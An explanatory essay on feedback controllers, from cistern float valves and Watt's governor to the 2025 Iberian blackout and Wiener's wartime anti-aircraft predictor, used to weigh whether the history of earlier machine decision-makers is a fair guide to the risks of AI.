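# Feedback controllers, autopilots and automated decision systems as earlier machine decision-makers

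## Feedback, purpose and the argument from earlier machines

A feedback controller measures a quantity, compares it with a target value and acts to reduce the difference. Steam engines had such controllers in the eighteenth century. Automatic machines now do much of the work of steering aircraft, trading shares, shooting at incoming missiles and working out who owes a government money, often with nobody approving each action. People cite this history in disputes about artificial intelligence. Some writers hold that AI is the latest in a long line of automatic machines, that people managed to stop and repair the earlier ones when they failed, and that they will probably manage to do the same with AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari takes nearly the opposite view, that AI is the first technology that decides anything for itself. Both positions depend on what a controller does and on what it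 means for a machine to decide.

### The control loop

A toilet cistern contains a complete control loop. An arm connects a float on the water to the inlet valve. After a flush, the float drops with the water and the arm opens the valve. As the tank refills, the float lifts the arm, which gradually closes the valve until it shuts at the full mark. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, traces the hydraulic principles of the flush toilet back to the precision clocks of ancient Alexandria.

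In general terms, the float is the sensor. The full mark is the set point, the target value that a controller is built or instructed to hold; a plumber changes it by bending the arm or turning a screw. The gap between the full mark and the actual level is the error signal, which here takes the form of a tilt in the arm. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the world. The system is a loop because the water the valve lets in changes the level the float measures.

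Here the valve works against the error. When the water is low, the valve lets more in and the level rises. Engineers call this negative feedback, where "negative" describes the direction of the response, not its merit. If someone uses the same parts but fits the linkage upside down, a rising float opens the valve. The rising water then lets in more water, so the error grows and the cistern floods. This is positive feedback.

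A loop like this corrects for disturbances without identifying their cause. The float valve refills the tank after a flush, makes up for a slow leak and allows for weak mains pressure. A toaster can't do this. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, describes how a person once held bread near a fire, watched it and adjusted, whereas the machine holds it at a fixed distance from a predictable heat source for a fixed time. All the judgement went into choosing that distance and time beforehand, so a frozen slice comes out pale if nothing in the toaster measures the bread.

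Feedback fails in its own way when a valve's float fills with water and sinks, because the valve then stays open however high the water rises. The flood is usually small because the valve can only admit water from one pipe. This limit is part of the valve's action range, which is everything a machine is physically or legally able to do with its outputs. Somebody can also close the stopcock, which is an override, a means by which a person or a separate device can stop or overrule the machine. The failure is contained if the surplus water drains away and a plumber replaces the float, since containment means stopping a failure before its harm spreads further and correcting its cause.

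People have given several answers to the question of whether the cistern wants to be full. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tied purpose to negative feedback in a 1943 paper. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated the thermostat as a limiting case of a thing with beliefs, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the thermostat's behaviour "wantlike" in *The Road to Wanting*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson goes further in BBVA OpenMind's *The Past Decade and Future of AI's Impact on Society*. She counts anything as intelligent if it can act appropriately and at the right time when not acting would be worse, and she accepts that plants and thermostats then qualify. Her definition is usable, but it is so broad that the continuity it establishes between thermostats and modern AI is no evidence about risk.

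### What "decide" can mean for a machine

In the weakest sense, a machine decides when it selects an output without a person's approval. The float valve does this, and so do some weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx close-in defence gun, the US Navy's Aegis combat system and the US Army's Patriot air and missile defence system among weapons that the United States and other countries have fielded for decades. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage targets without a human pulling the trigger for every shot. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes the general point that mandatory human control has never been standard practice when people delegate work to machines, in commerce or in war, and gives the autopilot as an example.

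A more demanding sense is choosing among plans, which requires a machine to predict what each possible action would lead to and rank the results. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a driver who has memorised a list of turns with one who has learned the street map. Only the driver with the map can plot a route between two new points. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, chose in this sense because it searched a tree of possible moves. In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht (2026) traces the ambition to build such machines to the 1940s, when mathematicians set out to design computers as ideal rational agents and settled on a definition of rationality that turns every decision into a statistical question of risk.

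Choosing a goal is different from pursuing one. Deep Blue chose its moves, but its engineers chose the goal of winning, and the machine could not replace it with another. Training makes the distinction less clear, because a system can learn a goal that no designer wrote in as a set point, but acquiring a goal is still not the same as choosing it. Some scholars require more of an agent. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that an agent must act with forethought, intentionality and the capacity to regulate and reflect on itself, and that present machines do none of this, so by her standard neither the cistern nor the chatbot has ever made a decision.

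Margaryan was answering Yuval Noah Harari, who has made several versions of his claim. At a London festival in September 2023, he called AI the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself, and contrasted it with the atom bomb, because a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). In F&D's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), he extended the claim to creating new ideas. In January 2026, in the Davos session transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he described AI as a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder.

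Harari's claim is false if deciding means selecting an output without approval. The atom bomb is a convenient comparison for him, and a Patriot battery would have been a harder one. He answers this objection in the podcast interview printed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024). A coffee machine that follows a programme and never learns is, he said, "just an automatic machine". In his account, it becomes an AI when it has watched a customer for weeks, predicts that they will want an espresso and makes one unasked, and even more so when it invents a new drink. This claim is better because it concerns where a machine's decisions come from, so a float valve is not a counterexample.

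The claim is also smaller than Harari's knife metaphor suggests, because the knife in the metaphor chooses its own goal. His main real-world case in the same interview is social media recommendation algorithms. Companies set these algorithms the goal of increasing the time people spend on a platform, and through trial on billions of users, the algorithms arrived at content that provokes hate, fear and greed. The harm he describes is grave, and no executive planned it, but the algorithms found a means to a goal the companies had set.

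### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the argument from earlier machines runs as follows.

1. Machines have long made decisions without a person approving each one.
2. Modern AI differs from those machines only in scope and generality.
3. People contained the failures of those machines.
4. The record of those failures is therefore a fair base rate for the risk from AI.

Step 2 is the continuum argument, the claim that AI is not different in kind from earlier automatic controllers. Generality here means the range of goals and situations that one system can handle without being rebuilt. Step 4 looks like a conclusion, but it adds the assumption that the record of earlier controllers is a guide to AI because their mechanisms are similar.

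Writers tend to rely on one or two of these steps and leave the rest unstated. People who agree on little else accept step 1. In *Thinking about People Who Think like Machines*, the physicist Haim Harari (2015) thought it obvious that machines take decisions and make choices, and was skeptical of fears that they would control the world. Americans for Responsible Innovation starts from the same fact and asks for military AI to be certified before the government awards a contract.

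Erik Larson makes the continuum argument most plainly. He wrote in 2016 that AI is just automation and repeated the claim in *Surprise* (Mind Matters, 2025), where he quotes the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna making the same point. Larson grants that large language models are a real advance and calls them "Wide AI" because they can converse on a broad range of topics. Step 2 allows that concession in nearly the same words. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, replying to an essay co-written by Yuval Noah Harari, saw more of a continuum than the essay described. In his view, AI expands the role that algorithms already play and is not a leap into a nonhuman world.

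Containment (step 3) matters most to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is a normal technology and that institutions can learn to control it as they learned to control others. The step to a base rate is most nearly explicit in *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy. The essay concedes that if AI really were like nothing before it, the absence of widespread job losses and social instability after two centuries of great inventions would be "much less reassuring". But it argues that AI does have precedents, because its core ideas are decades old and no sharp boundary separates narrow systems from general ones. It concludes that the historical record is still reassuring and that AI's risks will be manageable in much the way that earlier ones were.

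Continuity and containment are separate matters, though people often treat an argument for one as an argument for the other. Continuity concerns how machines work, while containment concerns what people managed to do after the machines failed. Yudkowsky and Soares fully accept continuity, placing thermostats, wasps, beavers and humans on one path along which planning arrives in small steps. Yet their forecast is the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Giansiracusa, too, shares the worries of the people he criticises. Someone could just as coherently hold the opposite pair of views, believing that a system able to follow a written instruction differs in kind from every float valve, and expecting it to be safer for that reason, since its operators could explain to it in ordinary language what they meant. A believer in continuity could also deny that anyone contained the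 old failures, if the correction came only after people had died.

Even if continuity and containment both hold, the base rate doesn't follow. The argument says that AI differs from earlier controllers only in scope and generality, but containment may have depended on those properties. If a float valve working on the same principle as the one in a cistern controlled the gates of a reservoir above a town, a sunken float could drown people. The failure stayed small in the home because the valve had a narrow range of action and the stopcock was within reach, and a change of scope can remove both safeguards. The historical cases can help settle whether containment did depend on scope and generality.

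### Base rates and the choice of cases

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class. An insurer pricing a policy for a 19-year-old driver can't know whether he will crash, so it starts from the share of drivers his age who crashed last year. But he also lives in a quiet village, drives a small car and has two speeding fines. Each of these facts puts him in a different class with a different rate, and arithmetic alone can't settle which class to use. A sensible rule is to use the class most like the new case that still has enough members to give a reliable rate.

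With AI, the two halves of that rule are hard to satisfy together. ITIF's class is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, telecommunications and digital computing. It counts only about half a dozen of these in modern times, and they mostly did not act on their own. It is also unclear what should count as a bad outcome, since ITIF lists climate change among the downsides of these technologies and still judges their overall effect overwhelmingly positive. Language-model agents would be the closest class, but their history is only a few years long. These are trained language models run in a loop with tools, so that they act, receive the result and act again. Earlier machine decision-makers fall in between, because they are more like AI than electricity is and have been in use long enough for failures to appear.

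The cases that follow come from that middle group, but they are not a random sample of it. People remember them because something went wrong or because the idea behind the machine proved influential, whereas most failures of automatic devices, such as cisterns, go unreported. The cases are therefore better evidence of how failures begin, spread and stop than of how often they happen.

The series begins with governors and thermostats, the simplest loops, and the power grid, where many such loops act on one another. The anti-aircraft predictor of the Second World War added prediction and led to the 1943 paper about purpose. With autopilots, lives are at stake, but a trained person is present to override the machine. Trading algorithms act too fast for a person to override them, and they react to each other. Automated air defence systems have the authority to kill. Robodebt, the Australian scheme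 that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their incomes, had no physical actuator. It was closer to the toaster than to the cistern because it applied a fixed rule in bulk, with little to measure whether the result was right. The series ends with language-model agents, whose risk the other cases are supposed to help predict.

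## Governors, thermostats and the power grid

James Watt's steam engines drove mills, where the load changed all day as workers started and stopped their machines. With a fixed supply of steam, an engine speeds up when the load falls and slows when it rises. From 1788 Watt used a governor to even out the speed without an attendant at the valve. Two heavy balls hang on hinged arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage narrows the opening of the steam valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder, so the engine slows. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls sink and the valve opens again.

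The governor, like the float valve in a cistern, corrects for a disturbance without identifying its cause, which might be a belt that has slipped off or a stoker who has built up too much pressure.

A household thermostat is cruder because it can only turn the heat on or off. A typical one turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set point, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and changes nothing in between. The sensor can be a strip of two metals welded together. One metal expands more than the other as the room warms, so the strip bends and trips a switch. The two-degree gap is there because, with a single switching temperature, the slightest draught would switch the boiler on and off. The temperature therefore drifts up and down within this range all day.

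### A room at 20°C

Suppose a room loses 0.2 kW of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outdoors. If it is 0°C outside and the set point is 20°C, holding the room there takes 0.2 × 20 = 4 kW. A heater fixed at 4 kW would keep the room at 20°C until the weather changed.

Proportional control sets the heat in proportion to the error. At 1 kW per degree of error, the heater supplies nothing when the room is at 20°C, so the room cools. As the error grows, the heater supplies more, until the heat coming in equals the heat going out. This happens when 1 × (20 − T) = 0.2 × T, so the temperature T settles at 16.7°C. At 4 kW per degree, it settles at 19.0°C, and for any strength k, at 20k / (k + 0.2). A larger k shrinks the shortfall but never removes it, because the heater supplies heat only while the room is below 20°C.

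Integral action removes the shortfall. The controller keeps a running total of past error and adds heat in proportion to the total. While the room is below 20°C the total grows, and the heat grows with it. The total can stop changing only when the error is zero, and by then it is holding the heater at a steady 4 kW with no help from the proportional part. Nobody told the controller how leaky the room was or how cold the day. (Theorists dispute whether a device like this contains a model of its surroundings.)

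The difference shows when the temperature outside falls to −10°C:

| Heating | Room at 0°C outside | Room at −10°C outside | Heat at −10°C outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 kW | 20.0°C | 10.0°C | 4.0 kW |
| Proportional, 1 kW per degree | 16.7°C | 15.0°C | 5.0 kW |
| Proportional, 4 kW per degree | 19.0°C | 18.6°C | 5.7 kW |
| With integral action | 20.0°C | 20.0°C | 6.0 kW |

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell made the same distinction in *On Governors* (1868). He used the term "moderator" for any regulator that acts on the machine in proportion to the speed error, and he included Watt's governor in this group. With a moderator, extra driving power always leaves the machine running a little fast, by an amount equal to the surplus power divided by the strength of the regulator. What Maxwell considered a true governor moves a separate part, which keeps increasing the resistance for as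 long as the machine runs too fast. In the simplest version, the machine also returns to the position it would have reached without the disturbance, which is valuable in a clockwork drive for a telescope.

### Overshoot, hunting and Maxwell's proof

Integral action can make the temperature overshoot the set point. Suppose the room has warmed from cold, and the running total stands at 5 kW when the temperature reaches 20°C. The heater is then putting in 1 kW more than the room loses, so the temperature keeps rising. The total falls only while the room is warmer than 20°C. If the total falls too far, the room then cools below 20°C. Engineers call repeated swings above and below the set point hunting.

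Delay also causes hunting, as in a shower at the end of a long pipe. Suppose the water is 8 degrees too cold and each turn of the tap takes half a minute to reach the shower head. A bather who corrects half the error each time gets errors of 8, 4, 2 and 1 degrees. If the bather corrects one and a half times the error, the water swings from 8 degrees too cold to 4 too hot to 2 too cold, and eventually settles at the right temperature. At two and a half times the error, the swings grow, from 8 too cold to 12 too hot to 18 too cold. If the bather turns the tap the wrong way by half the error each time, the water goes from 8 to 12 to 18 degrees too cold without swinging.

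Maxwell found that a disturbance in a governed machine can die away steadily, die away in shrinking swings, grow in widening swings, or grow steadily. Only the first two are acceptable. He showed that the outcome depends on the roots of an equation built from the machine's masses, frictions and strengths of response. The motion is stable if every root has a negative real part.

For a governor designed by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, the equation is a cubic, and Maxwell worked out the exact condition:

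(F/M + Y/B) × Y/B > G/B

Here M is the inertia of the machine and B that of the governor's moving part. F is the force on that part for each unit of speed error, G is how hard the part brakes the machine for each unit it moves, and Y is the friction that resists its motion. If Y is zero, the left side is zero and the condition fails, so a frictionless governor of this type always hunts. Maxwell's remedy was to hang the governor's weight in a thick liquid.

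Jenkin's machine could be adjusted to regulate faster. When the adjustments were turned up far enough, the governor began what Maxwell called a "dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked in time with it. The swings grew until the parts reached the ends of their travel, although nothing had broken and the governor was working as designed, only more strongly. Maxwell remarked that inventors usually considered only how a machine was meant to act.

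Maxwell could not fully determine the conditions for stability in more complicated machines. When he combined two governors, each with a known condition for stability, the resulting equation was of the fifth degree. He found that both conditions had to hold, but he could not prove that they were enough. The combined governor was already in use. Edward Routh published a general test for stability nine years later.

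### The blackout of 28 April 2025

A national power grid combines thousands of controllers that different companies own and tune. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts under EU rules. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and its first caused by excess voltage.

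Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends heavily on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment many times a second and does no net work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, and a surplus raises it. Lightly loaded transmission lines produce a surplus, so a grid's voltage can get too high on a mild, sunny day with no shortage of electricity.

Spain controlled the voltage on its grid partly by machine and partly by hand. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) lists the reactive power of generators and of the converter stations on direct-current links among the automatic means. Operators did the rest by switching lines, adjusting transformers, and connecting or disconnecting shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

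The automatic control was weaker than it looked. Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their real power output, regardless of the voltage, so there was no feedback loop. A solar farm that cut its output also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage when the grid might need it lowered. Conventional power stations had a reference value to follow, but several large ones met it less than 75% of the time, according to Power Magazine. The rules did not specify how quickly a station had to respond and set no financial penalty for falling short.

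In the half hour before the collapse, the grid oscillated twice. The first oscillation lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, at 0.63 cycles a second, and the panel traced it to unstable power converters in southern Spain. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds. Operators in Spain and France damped both by a standard procedure of reconnecting lines, cutting Spanish exports and setting the direct-current link to France to a constant flow. These steps left the lines carrying less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the swings lowered the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, and operators did not have time for the decisions and switching needed to connect the rest.

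The voltage climbed from 12:32:00. Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Rooftop solar systems began to switch themselves off. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, followed by 928 MW across five provinces in the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe. Their last alternating-current lines to France opened two seconds later, and the direct-current link stopped at 12:33:24.

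The devices that disconnected these plants are about as simple as a thermostat. An overvoltage relay measures the voltage, compares it with a threshold and opens a switch. This is negative feedback for the plant, because disconnection ends the excess voltage on its own equipment. But it was positive feedback for the grid, because each disconnected plant stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the remaining plants towards their own thresholds.

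The panel also found relays set to trip below the voltage that the rules required, and relays that tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a spike pass. The transformer near Granada tripped when its high-voltage side was at 417.9 kV, as Gouverneur records, well below the 435 kV upper limit for Spain's 400 kV grid. Even correct settings would have left little margin, because some generators had to stay connected only up to that same limit.

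Both countries had a last automatic defence that cuts off blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls. It worked as designed but did not change the outcome. It was designed for a shortage of generation, but the problem was excessive voltage, which cutting off customers does not lower. In the panel's simulations, more spinning machinery would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe either. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

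Restoring supply took most of a day. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reports that the connection with France restored power to a first substation at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Several regions then tried to restart from their own power stations, failed, and had to wait for power from their neighbours. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22, and every Spanish transmission substation was live by about 04:00. By 07:00, 99.95% of Spanish demand was being met.

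Automatic disconnection spread the failure inside Spain, but automatic disconnection at the border then helped to stop it there. Apart from those in a small area of southern France, people in the rest of Europe noticed nothing. Because the failure was contained, outside help was available. Human override played almost no part in the decisive minute and a half. Operators had reactors they could have connected, but an override is only available if there is time to use it. The panel therefore recommends relying less on people at that point in the system by switching the reactors automatically, along with voltage-responsive control at renewable plants and checks on relay settings.

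Containment also requires correcting the cause, and that work is unfinished. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel's mandate does not include following up on them. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that an ENTSO-E panel had blamed excess voltage for a blackout in North Macedonia as well.

None of the relays in the cascade learned, planned or predicted anything. So a controller's simplicity doesn't limit the harm it can contribute to, which depends on what it can switch and what else reacts to the result. Power returned within a day, as people who expect AI to be manageable can fairly point out. But the relays had protected the power stations by disconnecting them, so the stations could start again. Recovery would have been slower if the failure had destroyed the equipment needed to restore power.

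### Does a thermostat believe anything?

People readily talk about controllers as if they had opinions. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", quoted the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that a control left in a cold draught will "think" the whole room is cold (McCarthy, 1983). He had already defended such language in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979), arguing that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine.

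John McCarthy ascribed to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about whether the heat is on or about its own beliefs. He admitted that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat and that he was partly trying to provoke. The advantage of the vocabulary is that it applies to all thermostats, whether they measure temperature with a metal strip or a chip.

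His best example came from his own house, where the upstairs rooms had become too hot. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Both guesses were false. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. Describing the system in terms of beliefs gave him a list of faults to check. It also showed that the system had no way to register that the attempt had failed, so it could neither report the fault nor work around it.

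The philosopher John Searle disagreed, arguing in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that people speak metaphorically when they say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. They naturally describe tools in human terms because tools are extensions of human purposes. He held that a programmed computer, like a car, literally understands nothing. His argument was the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese characters and gives answers as good as a native speaker's. In a later book, Searle called the claim that a thermostat has three beliefs his favourite exaggeration about computers. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints the passage.

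McCarthy (1980) replied that Searle had misread him. He did not think that light switches and calculators have beliefs. He would ascribe beliefs to a system only where that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, as when an adult tells a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it. McCarthy was largely asking which descriptions are useful, while Searle was asking what is literally present in the machine, so a person could agree with both about the thermostat. The upstairs rooms were just as hot on either view, so deciding whether a controller literally has beliefs settles little about how it will fail.

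### Dennett's thermostat

Daniel Dennett tried to preserve the usefulness of talking about beliefs without treating belief as a mere manner of speaking. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physics. One can assume that it will do what its designer built it to do, as people do with an alarm clock. Or one can take the "intentional stance", treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. Dennett counts as a believer anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. A lectern isn't a believer, because saying that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what everyone already knew about its behaviour.

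Dennett counts the thermostat as a believer, but only barely. He first grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The device has no concept of heat or of a boiler. Its "beliefs" are about a particular boiler only because someone wired it to that boiler, and the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. It can believe only that something is too much one way or the other, and that a certain action will change it.

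He then gives the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose the fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition connects its internal states to more of the world and gives them a larger role in its reasoning, but also makes the device harder to reuse elsewhere. The plain thermostat would not register being moved to a train, while the rich one would either detect the change and adjust, or stop working. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is sensible, and people then say that it has beliefs about heat and about that particular room.

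Dennett argues that thermostats and human beings lie on a continuum, with "no magic moment" in the passage from a simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world around it. Fancier thermostats have more demanding representations, household robots would have still more demanding ones, and human beings are at the far end.

But he adds that the differences of degree are so large that understanding how a simple system works inside gives very little basis for understanding a complex one. He reasons that when engineers extend a system, ten per cent more inputs or ten per cent more freedom of action tends to multiply its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. The brain must have some compact way to avoid this growth, and studying thermostats won't reveal it.

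Dennett supports one premise of the argument from earlier machines, that AI differs from a governor in scope and generality, but he undercuts the inference from governors to AI. His warning concerns internal organisation, however, and some failures depend very little on that. Maxwell's condition applies to any loop with the same equation, and sophisticated agents that all withdraw at the same threshold could cascade much as the solar farms did. Studying simple controllers can therefore help explain how connected systems fail, even if it reveals little about what a complex system will try to do.

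### From the thermostat to the planner

In their essay for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a continuum of wanting that includes animals. In their view, a rock rolling downhill doesn't count as wanting anything, but it would begin to if it kept changing course to get out of ravines. A thermostat passes that modest test because it brings the house into a narrow range of temperatures under many conditions. However, it cannot predict consequences, search among actions or learn from results.

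If a thermometer sticks at 67°F when the set range starts at 70°F, the thermostat runs the heater indefinitely. It can't detect the fault because it doesn't predict how the reading should change when the heater is on. In the leaky room described earlier, with 0°C outside, a 6 kW heater left on in this way would raise the temperature to 30°C and hold it there, a limit set by the size of the heater. Integral action would not protect against this, because the total would keep growing from an error that wasn't real.

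A digger wasp leaves its cricket at the mouth of the burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to fetch the prey. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp dragged it back and inspected again, forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares interpret this difference as the beginnings of learning from failure, though they allow that a slightly less rigid set of reflexes could explain it. They also suggest that a beaver may imagine how a few more twigs would affect a leak, and reject a kind of twig that has already snapped, but they acknowledge that this is speculation.

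Their argument depends mainly on the claim that each increase in planning ability is useful, and less on the animals themselves. If a little planning were useless until an animal had a human amount of it, mice would have kept brains the size of a spider's and saved the energy. Because each increase helped, evolution kept favouring more planning, and "wantlike" behaviour increased along the way. The two writers can therefore accept continuity completely and still expect catastrophe. A sharp boundary between controllers and planners would at least give people something to watch for, but if every step is useful, people have a reason to take the next one.

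The progression from thermostats to more capable systems makes it plausible that the more capable ones will pursue outcomes more persistently. It doesn't show which outcomes they will pursue, so it doesn't establish that they will cause a catastrophe. The thermostat example can't settle that question, because a person set its target to 70 degrees.

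## The anti-aircraft predictor and the 1943 paper on purposeful machines

Watt's governor acts on an engine's current speed, but an anti-aircraft gunner can't simply aim at a bomber's current position, because the bomber will have moved by the time the shell arrives. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) puts the flight time of a Second World War shell at up to 20 seconds. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second covers two kilometres in that time, and gunners couldn't correct a shell's path after firing, so they had to predict where the bomber would be.

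The mathematician Norbert Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940, when German air raids on Britain were at their peak. Wiener worked at MIT, where engineers were studying servomechanisms, feedback controllers that make a position or movement follow a changing target. In early November, he suggested to them that an electrical network might estimate an aircraft's future positions from its past ones, as Masani (1990) recounts in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*. The engineer Julian Bigelow joined him that winter, and they spent the next two years on the anti-aircraft predictor.

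### From past track to future position

The obvious forecast takes the aircraft's present position and adds its velocity multiplied by the shell's flight time. Wiener (1942), in his final report on the project, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, explains that this forecast is fragile because no pilot flies perfectly straight through moving air and small tracking errors grow when a gunner projects them forward. Suppose the trackers measure the position once a second, with errors of up to 2 metres. Two successive positions can then give a speed that is wrong by 4 metres a second, which puts the forecast out by 80 metres after 20 seconds. Wiener counted a burst within about 40 yards (37 metres) as a hit.

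Measuring the speed over ten seconds cuts this error to 8 metres. But if the bomber turned during those ten seconds, the average is out of date.

Wiener faced the same conflict in his first design, a circuit that approximated a pure shift forward in time. He tested it on Bush's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, using tracks made up of straight segments. The better the circuit predicted along one segment, the more it overshot when the track changed direction. A gentler circuit was more stable but less accurate. He decided to use the statistics of real flight to choose the balance between accuracy and stability.

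His method worked from the last ten seconds of track. If P is the present position, d₀ the latest one-second movement and d₉ the oldest of the ten, the forecast for 20 seconds ahead is:

P + w₀d₀ + w₁d₁ + … + w₉d₉

The weights w₀ to w₉ minimize the average squared distance between the forecast and actual positions. Wiener calculated them from the track's autocorrelation, which measures how strongly movement at one moment is related to movement a given number of seconds later. If every weight is 2, the formula assumes the aircraft will fly for 20 seconds at its average velocity over the last ten. This is a memory-point method, which draws a straight line from a remembered position through the present one. Wiener's calculation allowed recent movements to count for more or less than older ones. It could help only if the statistics of one flight resembled those of the next, and Wiener said that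 whether they did was a question of fact.

The gunners wanted hits, and average squared error is a poor measure of them. A predictor that misses by 30 yards nine times in ten and by 1,000 yards the tenth time has an average squared error of about 100,800. One that always misses by 60 yards scores far better, at 3,600. But if shells are lethal within 40 yards, the first predictor destroys nine aircraft in ten and the second destroys none. Wiener wrote that his criterion had serious faults, and he used it because he had found no manageable way to calculate with hits directly.

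### The tests

To get data without aircraft, Bigelow built a clockwork apparatus that moved a light across a wall. A person tried to follow it with a second light, using a control that set the light's speed instead of its position and was designed to feel misleading. The task was too hard to do accurately, and the record of the person's errors looked something like an aircraft's track. Wiener reported that a circuit could predict these errors to a significant degree after he and Bigelow adjusted it to the statistics of earlier runs.

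The historian of science Peter Galison said in an interview in the magazine *Cabinet* that the officials who saw the device found it "uncanny", although it could predict only a couple of seconds ahead. Data from one pilot were also of little use for predicting another. In Galison's account, the machine started with an empty data set for each pilot and filled it during the run, and in that sense it learned. Wiener's report describes a less automatic procedure, in which the laboratory circuit's constants came from previous runs.

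In the summer of 1942, the officials overseeing the project asked for evidence about real flights before committing to a working predictor. Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases and laboratories and got records of two flights from the Anti-Aircraft Board at Camp Davis. Wiener took positions from one of them, course 303, at one-second intervals. He attributed variations slower than about 13.5 seconds to the aircraft and faster ones mostly to the people tracking it, and calculated his weights from the slower part.

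With ten seconds of past track and a lead of 20 seconds, Wiener found no substantial improvement over a memory-point method or existing practice. Two recorded flights are limited evidence, and a nearly straight course has little pattern for a more sophisticated formula to exploit. But a predictor that was harder to build and no better did not justify wartime production. In its foreword, the committee judged that these applications had no practical importance and that the general theory would find other uses.

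According to the same foreword, enemy pilots would stop flying straight if gunners became deadly enough against aircraft that did. No choice of weights could remove this difficulty. Wiener later distinguished such opponents, who change strategy to win, from nature, whose rules stay the same however closely scientists study them.

A different machine, the Bell Labs M9 director, went into service for aiming anti-aircraft guns. It was especially successful against the German V-1, according to the Computer History Museum. The V-1 was a flying bomb that an autopilot held on a steady course, with no pilot on board to evade fire.

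### From the pilot to purpose in general

Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, calls the predictor project unsuccessful but credits it with leading Wiener to think of purpose in terms of negative feedback. Wiener could not question the enemy pilot or look inside the cockpit. His calculation did not depend on whether an aircraft rocked from side to side because of its design, its pilot's handling or the wind. He treated pilot and aircraft as one servomechanism. He treated the gunner the same way, because the gunner also had measurable delays and habits.

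Wiener and Bigelow then joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to extend this treatment to machines and organisms in general. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, study an object entirely from outside. They consider its output, meaning the changes it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning the outside events that change it. They leave its internal structure to a separate kind of study, which they call functional. Behaviour, on their definition, is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Since almost everything behaves in this sense, they divide behaviour into narrower classes:

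| Class of behaviour | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The object does not supply the energy of its output | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active, purposeless | It supplies the energy, but its movement has no goal | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | It has a goal, but gets no signals from the goal during the action | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | Signals from the goal correct the action as it goes on | An amoeba following a source |
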